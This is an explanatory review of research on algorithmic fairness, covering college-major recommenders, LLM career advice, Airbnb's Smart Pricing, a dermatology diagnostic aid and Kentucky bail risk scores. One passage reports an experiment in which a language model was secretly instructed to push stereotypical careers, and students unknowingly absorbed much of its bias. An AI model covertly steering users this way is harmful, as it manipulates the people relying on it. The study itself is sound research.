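The researchers asked their participants which nudges might work, and 20 of the 202 replied. The respondents gave the highest rating, 4.20 out of 5, to an explanation of the system's fairness. Suggesting the subject as a minor instead of a new major got 4.10, which fits with how many students had already chosen a major. Success stories about people of the student's own gender got 3.30, and one participant objected that such stories make the group look like an anomaly. These ratings are opinions from a small, self-selected group about what would persuade them, and nobody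 in the survey received a nudge.

In *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) later found that educating users about gender bias increased acceptance, but not significantly. Women rated biased recommendations significantly higher than debiased ones, while men had no preference. The general preference for biased advice thus reappeared, at least among women. The male aversion that Wang and colleagues reported is harder to generalise, although the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

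### Advice from language models

Audits have also found gender bias in chatbots' advice on what to study. Zheng (2024), in *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, gave student profiles to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. For students with middling test scores, describing the student as LGBTQ+ instead of male halved the chance of a recommendation in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that suggestions from the open models Llama and Gemma matched men's interests better than women's. Women and transgender users still received many social-policy suggestions even when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background. Both audits tested older models and examined only their outputs, not what students did with the advice.

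Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *Contaminated Collaboration* with 123 university students. Each read a short biography of a fictional graduate and wrote a career plan for them. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a language model instructed to rely only on the person's experience and skills, and some with a model secretly instructed to favour stereotypical careers. The researchers classified occupations using American employment statistics and counted how often the recommended occupation matched the stereotype for the person's gender.

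| | Essays | Stereotypical recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 41 | 16 | 39% |
| Biased model | 42 | 30 | 71% |

None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. They only partly followed it, recommending stereotypically female occupations for about 70% of the women, compared with 93.5% for the model on its own. But much of its bias still reached their essays, so fixing such a model would do real good. In this experiment, removing the bias prevented the extra stereotyping, but students who used the neutral model did not stereotype significantly less than students who had no AI.

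The neutral model's figure was low largely because students who used it recommended male-dominated occupations for most people of both sexes, about 60% of the women and 62% of the men. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the goal is equal treatment or a wider range of choices for everyone.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) tested a model that always countered stereotypes, rather than a neutral one. The 414 participants wrote short stories on a phone, for example about a new president or a visit to the doctor, and most saw single-word suggestions as they typed. For each story, the suggestions either followed gender stereotypes or challenged them, for instance by offering "she" for the president.

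In some scenarios, suggestions that challenged the stereotype significantly increased the number of stories that went against it. But people overrode these suggestions more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that went against the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. Baumler and Daumé regard this effect as an upper limit on what debiasing the model can do in such a setting, because a realistic product would suggest men and women about equally often and so have a weaker effect.

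A writer who changes a fictional president from "she" to "he" does not have to fear discrimination or protect a career, so habit or expectation is a more likely explanation for that change than for a student's choice of major. Most real presidents are men, so some of these expectations are accurate, and the changes alone do not prove prejudice.

### When choices become training data

All of these experiments observed people once. A working recommender usually learns from its users' responses, so small differences in acceptance can build up. Suppose a debiased system suggests computer science to equal shares of men and women, and 50% of the men but only 30% of the women accept. Accepted suggestions are 1.67 times as common among men. If the operator retrains the system on these acceptances without debiasing it again, and it suggests the subject to each gender in proportion to how common acceptances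 were, men will get the suggestion 1.67 times as often. With the same acceptance rates, the ratio of men's to women's acceptances rises to 2.8 in the second round and 4.6 in the third.

Debiasing at every round would keep the ratio at 1.67. The ratio would fall only if women became more willing to accept the recommendation, perhaps because they saw more women entering the field. Wang and colleagues note that same-gender role models are among the most commonly cited ways to overcome gender bias in career choice.

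*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of loop for user activity. A system that always maximises immediate engagement gives more exposure to the group that already responds most. That group becomes more active, and the other gradually withdraws. A designer who cares about the long run may need to accept somewhat less engagement now and give the other group extra exposure so that it stays. According to the paper, no fairness intervention helps in every system, because the right one depends on how users respond. One option is to keep measuring and correcting, as Meta did with housing ads. Gohar and colleagues describe a ranking method, FairCo, whose controller does this by adjusting the ranking as user feedback arrives.

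Timing can matter as well. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) simulates how recommendations distribute attention among content creators. It finds that if users always hold out for the best option, unfairness can become irreversible, and from some starting points no recommender can reduce it. It proposes an intervention for new platforms, whose users have no history yet. A bad start should be easier to correct with college majors than with creators, because each year brings new students who have not chosen.

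Removing bias can even slow progress towards equality between groups. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simulated employment service that uses a prediction model to decide which jobseekers get targeted help. Two groups of jobseekers started with unequal skills. With a biased model, inequality between the groups had fallen by the end of the simulation, but the system was unfair to individuals because it did not treat similar people alike. The jobseekers were synthetic, so the result shows only that this trade-off is possible. The same trade-off could arise in a college-major recommender if its operator wanted to close an existing gender gap. Giving the same suggestions to men and women with the same interests would not reduce differences in interests between men and women.

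## Airbnb's race-blind pricing tool

Unlike the Maryland students, who could turn down a recommender's suggestions one at a time, hosts on the home-rental website Airbnb choose whether to let the company's Smart Pricing software set their prices at all. The software ignores race, and it narrowed the earnings gap between the White and Black hosts who used it. But Black hosts were much less likely to use it, and the gap among all hosts grew after its launch. Nobody had debiased Smart Pricing, so this case cannot show a correction failing, but it does show that a tool's effect can depend heavily on take-up, the share of people offered the tool who use it.

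In June 2015 Airbnb began suggesting prices that hosts could accept manually. Smart Pricing, a free tool, followed in November. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), both features use the same machine-learning model of local supply and demand, but Smart Pricing changes the price automatically, within limits the host sets. Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021) reports that Airbnb says it created the tool partly to address earnings disparities between White and Black hosts. That gap is therefore a fair measure of the tool.

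### How the study worked

In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) treated the launch as a natural experiment, in which researchers do not decide who adopts a change. They followed 9,396 randomly sampled properties in seven large American cities from July 2015 to August 2017. The hosts of 2,118 of these properties turned the tool on at some point.

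Airbnb does not publish hosts' race, so the researchers trained an image classifier on public collections of face photographs and used it to label hosts' profile pictures as White, Black or other. The *Web Appendix for Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* reports that the classifier was 92.5% accurate. At that rate, about 700 labels would be wrong in a sample where only about 1,000 hosts were labelled Black. Random labelling errors mix the groups, which usually makes differences between them look smaller than they are.

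Hosts who adopt a pricing tool differ from those who do not, so a plain comparison of their earnings would mislead. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They used 44 characteristics of the host, property and neighbourhood to estimate each host's probability p of adopting the tool.
2. They gave each adopter a weight of 1/p and each non-adopter a weight of 1/(1 − p). Among 100 hosts with a 20% chance of adopting, the 20 adopters count five times each and the 80 others count 1.25 times each, so both sides have a total weight of 100.
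3. They compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' daily revenue rises from $70 to $80 while similar non-adopters' revenue rises from $70 to $74, the estimated effect is $6.

In the unweighted data, adopters' revenue had already risen by about $11 a day relative to other hosts' before they turned the tool on, so a simple comparison would have counted some of that growth as an effect of the tool. After weighting, the two groups' revenue trends before adoption did not differ significantly.

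### What users gained

Before the launch, White hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties in comparable places. Mehta reports in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that the two groups charged similar prices, but Black hosts' properties had 20% fewer bookings. The researchers attribute this to racial bias among guests. Differences they could not measure, such as the quality of the furnishings, may also have contributed.

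Adopters' prices fell by 5.7% on average, and their daily revenue rose by 8.6%. Rotman Insights Hub, a publication of Mehta's business school, puts the gains at $13.92 a day for Black hosts and $5.22 for White hosts. The $8.70 difference reduces the original $12.16 gap to about $3.50, which matches the 71.3% reduction reported in the study.

The tool cut prices by similar amounts for Black and White hosts, but Black hosts' bookings responded more. In the high season, the share of available nights that guests booked rose by 14 percentage points for Black hosts and 6 for White hosts.

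However, a host's profit can fall even when revenue rises. A 5.7% price cut that raises revenue by 8.6% implies about 15% more booked nights. A host who used to rent ten nights at $100 would rent about 11.5 nights at $94 and take in $86 more. If each extra night costs more than about $57 in cleaning, supplies and effort, the host is worse off.

The 71.3% figure is also much less certain than it looks, because it rests on only 150 Black adopters. When the researchers matched adopters with similar non-adopters instead of weighting them, the sample included only 97 Black adopters, and the extra gain for Black hosts fell to $4.90, which was not statistically significant. A third method, which built an artificial comparison group for the adopters, gave $7.58, with a 95% confidence interval from about $1.50 to $13.60, or 13% to 112% of the original gap. Black hosts probably did gain more than White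 hosts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Hosts also chose whether to use Smart Pricing, which is a problem because weighting can balance only what the researchers measured. A host who has just decided to take renting more seriously might turn on the tool and improve the listing in the same month, and the method would attribute the effects of both to the tool. In the appendix, the researchers estimate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to cancel their results. One that shifted the probability of adoption by 3.4 percentage points, from an average of 19.5%, could cancel the racial difference in gains, while cancelling the average gain would take a shift of 8.3 points. The researchers consider both results fairly robust by the standards of similar studies, but the racial difference is the less robust of the two.

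Another weakness is that some of the booking data are estimates. From December 2015, the data supplier, AirDNA, could no longer see whether an unavailable night had been booked by a guest or blocked by the host, so it used its own algorithm to estimate which. AirDNA claims a 5% margin of error, which the researchers could not verify.

### How unequal take-up can widen a gap

Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021) reports that Black hosts were 41% less likely than White hosts to adopt the tool. Summary statistics in the appendix support this, implying that about 24% of White hosts and 15% of Black hosts turned it on.

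A tool's effect on a group's average income is a weighted average of the gain to users and the gain to everyone else. If non-users gain nothing, then

average gain = take-up × gain per user

The gap between two groups therefore grows whenever this product is larger for the group that was already ahead, even if each user in the other group gains more. The table shows an invented example of this next to the same calculation with the Airbnb estimates.

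| | Invented case, A / B | Airbnb, White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 50% / 25% | 24.4% / 14.7% |
| Daily gain per user | $10 / $14 | $5.22 / $13.92 |
| Average gain across the group | $5.00 / $3.50 | $1.27 / $2.05 |
| Change in the overall gap | grows by $1.50 | shrinks by about $0.80 |

In the invented case, the tool narrows the gap among users by $4 but widens it in the population. With the Airbnb figures, the population gap narrows. Black hosts adopted the tool at about 60% of the rate of White hosts, so they would have fallen further behind as a group only if each Black user had gained less than about 1.7 times as much as each White user, and they gained about 2.7 times as much. The population gap also narrows with the estimates from the matched sample and from the artificial comparison group.

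The gap among all hosts did grow. Tech Brew reports that it rose 20%, from $19.80 a day before Smart Pricing to $23.70 afterwards. The starting figure is higher than $12.16, probably because it does not adjust for differences between properties. By the study's own estimates, low adoption among Black hosts cannot fully explain the increase, although the study's abstract and most press reports name low adoption as the cause.

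Smart Pricing could still have widened the gap if hosts who used it took bookings from hosts who did not. Equal losses for all non-users would hardly change the gap, because most hosts of both races were non-users. To produce the reported increase, Black non-users would have had to lose about $5.50 a day while White non-users lost nothing. This is possible if guests who book with Black hosts are quicker to switch to a cheaper listing, but the appendix does not test for it by race. Alternatively, the increase may have had nothing to do with the tool, since a comparison of 2015 with 2017 includes everything else that changed on Airbnb in those years.

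The estimates suggest that low take-up among Black hosts prevented much of the tool's potential benefit. If Black hosts had adopted it as often as White hosts, their average gain would have been $3.40 instead of $2.05, and the overall gap would have shrunk by about $2.10 instead of $0.80.

### Why hosts stayed away

Nobody has established why fewer Black hosts adopted the tool. Hosts on an Airbnb forum praised it for saving time, while others distrusted it or Airbnb's motives, or found its prices too low. The researchers did not break these comments down by race. Differences in property or neighbourhood do not fully explain this, because a racial gap in adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for them. In *AI can help address inequity* (2021), the same researchers argue that companies have to earn users' trust for such tools to reduce inequality.

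They also suggest that Airbnb promote the tool to particular Black hosts. They divided hosts into four groups by the level of education in their neighbourhood. Black users in the second-highest group gained the most, about $24 a day. Take-up among Black hosts was especially low in the highest group, but the researchers would leave these hosts out of a campaign because their gain was not statistically significant. This is a weak reason, because their estimated gain was about $18 a day, more than in either of the two lowest groups. The estimate was too imprecise to be significant, so it is unclear from the data whether these hosts would benefit.

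### One price for two demand curves

Zhang and colleagues also argue that ignoring race may make the tool's prices worse. A demand curve describes how bookings change with price. If guests avoid Black hosts unless the price is low enough, equivalent homes have different demand curves depending on the host's race, and a model without data on race will average the two. Because White hosts supply most of the data, the resulting price will be closer to the best price for White hosts than to the best price for Black hosts.

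In this example, two flats are identical, but one has a White host and the other a Black host. At price P, guests book a share 0.9 − 0.003P of the White host's nights and 0.9 − 0.0036P of the Black host's. At $150, these shares are 45% and 36%, so the Black host gets 20% fewer bookings, as in the study. Daily revenue is the price times this share. The race-blind price in the table maximises average revenue when there are seven White hosts for every Black host, roughly the ratio in the sample.

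| | Price, White / Black | Daily revenue, White / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts overprice | $160 / $160 | $67.20 / $51.84 | $15.36 |
| One race-blind price | $146 / $146 | $67.45 / $54.66 | $12.79 |
| Best price for each host | $150 / $125 | $67.50 / $56.25 | $11.25 |

The race-blind price leaves both hosts better off than before, and helps the Black host more. But compared with the best available price, it still costs the Black host $1.59 a day and the White host 5 cents. Even the best prices leave most of the gap between the hosts, because they don't change guests' preferences.

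The evidence for this argument is indirect. The larger rise in Black hosts' bookings suggests that they face a different demand curve, but nobody has tried race-specific prices on Airbnb, so the benefit of such prices remains a prediction.

One obstacle to trying them is that American law, Mehta writes, prohibits the explicit use of race in algorithmic predictions. The researchers suggest using characteristics that correlate with race instead, such as local education and income. They acknowledge that this could also be unlawful if it affected racial groups differently, and that it would work less well because the characteristics they tested predict a host's race only weakly. A White host in a poorer neighbourhood could get a price meant for a Black host, while a Black host in a richer neighbourhood might not get it.

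There is also a moral objection. In the example, Airbnb would advise a Black host to charge $25 a night less than a White neighbour for an identical flat, because some guests are prejudiced. The host would have to accommodate more guests to earn more, and the company would be adapting to the prejudice instead of opposing it. A defender could reply that the prejudice already costs the host money, that the host is free to refuse, and that withholding useful advice does not make guests any fairer. This is a reasonable case for telling hosts how their own bookings respond to price, which does not require Airbnb to classify anyone by race, but a weaker one for setting lower prices automatically, since a host might never learn the reason for them.

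People can still see information that is hidden from software, such as gender when an employer hides it from a hiring algorithm. Mehta therefore suggests hiding the host's photograph from guests until they book. He warns that this could backfire, because guests might guess a host's race from the name or decor, or avoid neighbourhoods with many Black residents.

### Airbnb's response

Airbnb told the press in May 2021 that the number of active US listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years, as the company taught hosts about the tool's benefits. Tech Brew's *An Airbnb algorithm with the power to help decrease racial disparities* (2021) reports that the company planned to examine use of the tool by perceived race, but would not say whether it would open its data to independent auditors. This growth does not show that the racial gap in take-up shrank. If take-up had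 risen by half in both groups, from 24% to 36% and from 15% to 22%, the gap would have grown from 9 to 14 percentage points.

The company already had a way to check through Project Lighthouse, an internal programme it launched in 2020 (unrelated to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports) to measure how people's outcomes on the site differ by perceived race. Airbnb first used it to compare how often hosts accept Black and White guests, and *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) explains how the company can do this without identifying individuals. Cathy O'Neil, whose auditing firm helped develop the programme, said of the Smart Pricing result that "we gave them the tools to figure that out themselves". An employee on Airbnb's anti-discrimination team told Tech Brew that its five full-time members had no capacity to look for such problems.

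No later figures on take-up by race appear to be public. Newer evidence on earnings comes from *Navigating Racial Bias in the Sharing Economy* (2024), which analyses all US Airbnb listings from May 2015 to April 2023 and finds that non-White hosts charged less, received fewer bookings and left the site at higher rates than White hosts.

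## A diagnostic aid for skin disease

Black hosts on Airbnb missed much of the benefit of Smart Pricing because few of them turned it on. A tool can also help one group less even when everyone uses it. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed doctors photographs of skin diseases, followed by suggestions from an AI system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The suggestions made doctors more accurate on both. But primary-care doctors improved more on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin.

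### The experiment

The researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, mostly through an online survey platform for physicians. The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who diagnosed at least ten images and passed a simple check by recognising acne. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but more than three quarters showed one of eight, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. Such diseases often look different on dark skin. For example, the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

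The researchers classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Online workers estimated the skin type in each image, and dermatologists corrected their estimates. The researchers counted types 1 to 4 as light and types 5 and 6 as dark, so 32% of the images showed dark skin.

The aid was a neural network that sorted images into nine classes, one for each of the eight main diseases and one for everything else. Earlier work had found that training on diverse images can close accuracy gaps between skin tones, so the researchers trained the network on 31,219 images from diverse collections. On the main diseases, it correctly classified 58% of dark-skin images and 56% of light-skin images. Its accuracy over all 364 images was 47%. The researchers also made an enhanced version, meant to imitate future systems, by correcting a random 65% of the network's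 errors. On the main diseases, this version correctly classified 82% of dark-skin images and 84% of light-skin images. Each doctor got one of the two versions at random.

Each image went through three steps:

1. The doctor typed up to three diagnoses, with the likeliest first.
2. If the aid disagreed, the website showed its suggestion. The doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or put it first.
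3. The website revealed the correct diagnosis.

Doctors knew that the aid made mistakes but not how many, though the third step let them find out as they went along.

The researchers did not test doctors with a biased aid, so the experiment shows the effect of an evenly accurate aid but not the effect of removing an aid's bias. A biased aid might have widened the gap further.

### Accuracy with and without the aid

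On the eight main diseases, the ordinary aid raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary-care doctors. The final list could hold four diagnoses instead of three, but this explains little of the increase, because replacing the third diagnosis with the aid's suggestion lowers the final figures by only one percentage point.

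Without the aid, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care doctors' were three points less accurate. The ordinary aid widened the gap for primary-care doctors by five points, both for leading diagnoses (p = 0.008) and for full lists of diagnoses (p = 0.048). It did not significantly change the gap for dermatologists.

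These averages and gaps imply the following approximate levels for primary-care doctors, if 32% of their diagnoses were of dark skin.

| Primary-care doctors, ordinary aid | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, without aid | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with aid | 25% | 17% | 8 points |
| Correct diagnosis on the list, without aid | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
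| Correct diagnosis on the list, with aid | 50% | 41% | 9 points |

The study's regression gives a somewhat smaller overall gain for leading diagnoses, so the improvement on dark skin may have been closer to three points than to six.

It is less certain that the aid affected the two kinds of doctor differently than that it widened the gap among primary-care doctors. Its effect on the gap differed between the two groups by four points for leading diagnoses, which could be due to chance, and by eight points for full lists, which was statistically significant.

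### Why primary-care doctors gained less on dark skin

The aid's accuracy cannot explain the wider gap, since the ordinary version was right slightly more often on dark skin. There were also more errors to correct on dark skin. Without help, primary-care doctors got the leading diagnosis wrong on 86% of light-skin images and 89% of dark-skin ones. If the aid was as likely to be right on these images as on the rest, it offered a useful correction on 0.86 × 0.56 = 48% of light-skin images and 0.89 × 0.58 = 52% of dark-skin ones. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin, so doctors turned roughly 22% of these corrections into a correct leading diagnosis on light skin and 11% on dark skin. If the rate had been 22% on both, the gap would have narrowed from three points to about two.

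The aid may have been right mainly on images that doctors had already diagnosed correctly, which would leave fewer chances for a useful correction. If it was right on all of those images, the two rates would be about 25% and 12%. Even if it was right on all of them for dark skin, but for light skin was right only where doctors were wrong, the rates would still be about 19% and 12%. So the difference must come mostly from what doctors did with the suggestions.

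Wrong suggestions from the aid can explain little of the gap, although Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that they might have misled doctors more often on dark skin. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the aid was wrong. They put a wrong suggestion first more often when every diagnosis on their list was already wrong (14% of the time for primary-care doctors), but replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

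It is more likely that primary-care doctors accepted fewer correct suggestions on dark skin, perhaps because they did not recognise them as correct. Groh and colleagues suggest something similar, that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Without the aid, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis for dark skin than for light skin. Dermatologists showed no significant difference by the patients they saw. Two thirds of primary-care doctors and one third of dermatologists said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients.

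Alternatively, doctors may have trusted the aid less on dark skin and overridden it more, a form of selective compliance. Trust did affect their choices. On 236 images where both versions of the aid made the same suggestions, primary-care doctors changed their lists in 61% of cases with the enhanced version and 54% with the ordinary one, presumably because they had learned from the feedback how reliable their version was. But the feedback gave them no reason to trust the aid less on dark skin, and general doubts about how well AI works on dark skin would probably have affected dermatologists too.

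The evidence therefore favours poor recognition over distrust, but it is inconclusive because the published results do not break down acceptance by skin tone. Other researchers could check this with the experimental data, which are public. On dark skin, doctors who cannot recognise a correct suggestion should accept fewer correct suggestions but no fewer wrong ones, whereas doctors who distrust the aid should accept fewer of both.

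The website's layout does not seem to have caused the gap. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers reversed the order of the three buttons, so the button for making the suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom. These doctors chose that button nine points less often and more often added the suggestion lower on their list. The reversal cut the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 points for dermatologists, more than their average gain from the aid with the original order, and by seven points for primary-care doctors. It did not significantly affect whether doctors used a suggestion at all, or how the aid's benefit varied with skin tone. The gap also widened for full lists, where order does not count, so doctors were not merely placing correct suggestions lower on the list for dark skin.

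### A wider gap and better diagnoses

Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* (2024) quotes Groh as saying "it's not the AI that is biased, it's how physicians use it". The press release also reports that accuracy improved significantly for all skin tones. By the estimates in the table, primary-care doctors would correctly diagnose about 110 of 1,000 patients with dark skin without the aid and 170 with it. Patients with dark skin fell further behind patients with light skin but were better off than before, which is the opposite of levelling down.

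Whether the gap widened depends partly on how one measures it. For full lists, it grew from four points to nine. As a ratio, it shrank slightly, with accuracy on dark skin rising from 78% of the light-skin figure to 82%. But the relative gap in missed diagnoses grew, from 5% more misses on dark skin to 18% more. All three comparisons use the same four numbers, so anyone who reports only one of them is choosing which conclusion readers will draw. Reporting each group's accuracy avoids this problem.

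Withdrawing the aid would bring back the smaller gap, but doctors would make about 60 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients with dark skin and 110 fewer per 1,000 with light skin. That is hard to defend if a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. The wider gap does more harm if patients compete, for example if those with a correct diagnosis move ahead in the queue for a scarce treatment. The wider gap also reflects a benefit that patients with dark skin are missing. If doctors had used correct suggestions equally well on both skin tones, they would have correctly diagnosed nearly 60 more patients with dark skin in every 1,000.

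The best alternative may be to see a dermatologist. Dermatologists working without the aid put the correct diagnosis first for roughly 24% of dark-skin images, compared with 17% for primary-care doctors using the ordinary version. Primary-care doctors were already 4.4 percentage points more likely to say they would refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist. In practice, these referrals could make up for some of the missed diagnoses if patients can get an appointment.

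### More accurate aids

Xu, Groh and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with 153 primary-care doctors. Each diagnosed 12 images, half showing dark skin, and the researchers selected the images so that the aid would be right about 79% of the time. With the aid, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 11.5% to about 33%, and the gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9.

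In a second experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The researchers had debiased the aid for this task with a training method that discourages a network from encoding skin tone. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7.

Neither result proves that the gap narrowed. The doctors' gap was not statistically significant before or after they saw the aid's advice. The 95% confidence interval for their gap after the advice runs from 1.8 points in favour of dark skin to 7.6 in favour of light skin, so the true gap could have grown. The public's gap was statistically significant only without the aid, but the confidence interval for their gap with the aid still includes the original 3.3 points.

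Still, the results fit a pattern that Xu and colleagues see across the two studies. They report that the enhanced aid in the 2024 experiment also reduced the gap among primary-care doctors, and that only the ordinary aid widened it. If so, the gap grew with the aid that was two points more accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and shrank with the aid that was two points less accurate on dark skin. These small differences in a fairness metric mattered less than the aid's overall accuracy.

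Poor recognition could explain this. A doctor can simply accept the advice of an aid that is nearly always right, but has to judge each suggestion from one that is wrong about half the time. Judging a suggestion takes knowledge of how the disease looks on that skin. A doctor who always follows an aid will be as accurate as the aid for each group, and so will have the same gap in accuracy between groups.

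People who follow an aid this closely also copy its mistakes. When the aid was wrong, its advice lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points if it gave only a prediction and a confidence level, and by 21.1 points if a language model explained the prediction. Wrong advice barely affected the doctors. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so they also had few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

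### From photographs to patients

These experiments measured answers on a website. The doctors saw a single photograph and could not examine the patient, ask about symptoms or order a test, so their accuracy in a clinic would probably be higher. Groh and colleagues took their images mainly from textbooks and online collections, and chose them to cover all skin tones, not to match the patients a doctor usually sees. Nobody received treatment, and the scoring treated a missed case of eczema the same as a missed lymphoma.

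The measure of skin tone is also rough. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compares several scales against a device that measures colour and concludes that Fitzpatrick type is not a proxy for skin tone. The 2024 findings still held when the researchers moved the line between light and dark on the scale.

Other evidence is scarce. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports a literature search from June 2026 that found 16 studies comparing how accurately doctors or medical students diagnosed skin disease on different skin tones. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them. Only the 2024 experiment tested an AI aid. Only three studies used real clinical cases, and none took place where most patients have darker skin.

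Diagnostic aids that are equally accurate across skin tones are also unusual. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, reviewed eight studies of AI models working alone, most of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. In a Ugandan test, one app correctly diagnosed 17% of images of the darkest skin type, compared with a reported 69.9% on light skin. Even a doctor who uses such an aid well can hardly benefit from it on dark skin, so developers still have good reason to remove this kind of bias.

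England's health service already relies on human review to protect patients with darker skin. It is introducing DERM, an AI system that assesses suspected skin cancers and can work autonomously once a hospital is confident in using it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout a three-year trial period. DERM has performed about as well on these patients as on others, but they account for few of the cases so far. NICE, which evaluates medical technologies for the service, also calls for review by a "healthcare professional" in these cases. The 2024 experiment involved a different task, but its results suggest that it matters whether this professional is a dermatologist or a generalist.

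## Risk scores in American courts

Primary-care doctors used an aid less when the patient had dark skin, even though it was equally accurate across skin tones. American judges are just as free to ignore risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In Kentucky, a law that advised judges to drop money bail for lower-risk defendants helped White defendants almost twice as much as Black defendants. In Virginia, judges' departures from the scores varied with the defendant's race and age, and leniency toward young defendants kept many of them out of jail and prison. Nobody had debiased either tool, so these cases show how judges use a common score but are not examples of a failed correction.

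### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the person can go home to await trial. Judges often set money bail, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in custody before his trial.

From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky court officers scored defendants with a fixed 12-question checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Race was not on the checklist. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points.

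In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Following it would have required a large change, since it covered 90% of cases and judges had been granting lenient bail in 32%.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Lenient bail for the first group rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31%. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the rise may come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges already used the risk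 level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

It is not obvious why a recommendation should matter to judges who already know the risk level. Albright's answer is that it protects them from blame. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

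where misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date, and the costs are the criticism the judge expects. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, for which the judge expects blame of 10, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail, for which the judge expects blame of 1. The two sides are 1 and 0.5, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature's recommendation takes some of the blame and cuts the judge's share to 4, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant.

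The best evidence for this comes from people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero points. Judges could already see that they were low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This rules out new information as the main explanation. It doesn't prove that judges were avoiding blame, because some may have thought they should do as the legislature asked.

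The number of people who left jail changed much less. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The rise was probably small partly because many defendants who would have faced money bail could have paid it.

### The same advice in different counties

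An earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024), estimated the effect separately by race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Lenient bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

Before the law took effect, Black and White defendants with the same risk score had similar chances of lenient bail. Afterwards, among defendants covered by the law's recommendation, White defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it. There was no consistent gap among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

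If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail overall, because more of them scored as high risk. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so judges' discretion accounts for about two thirds of it.

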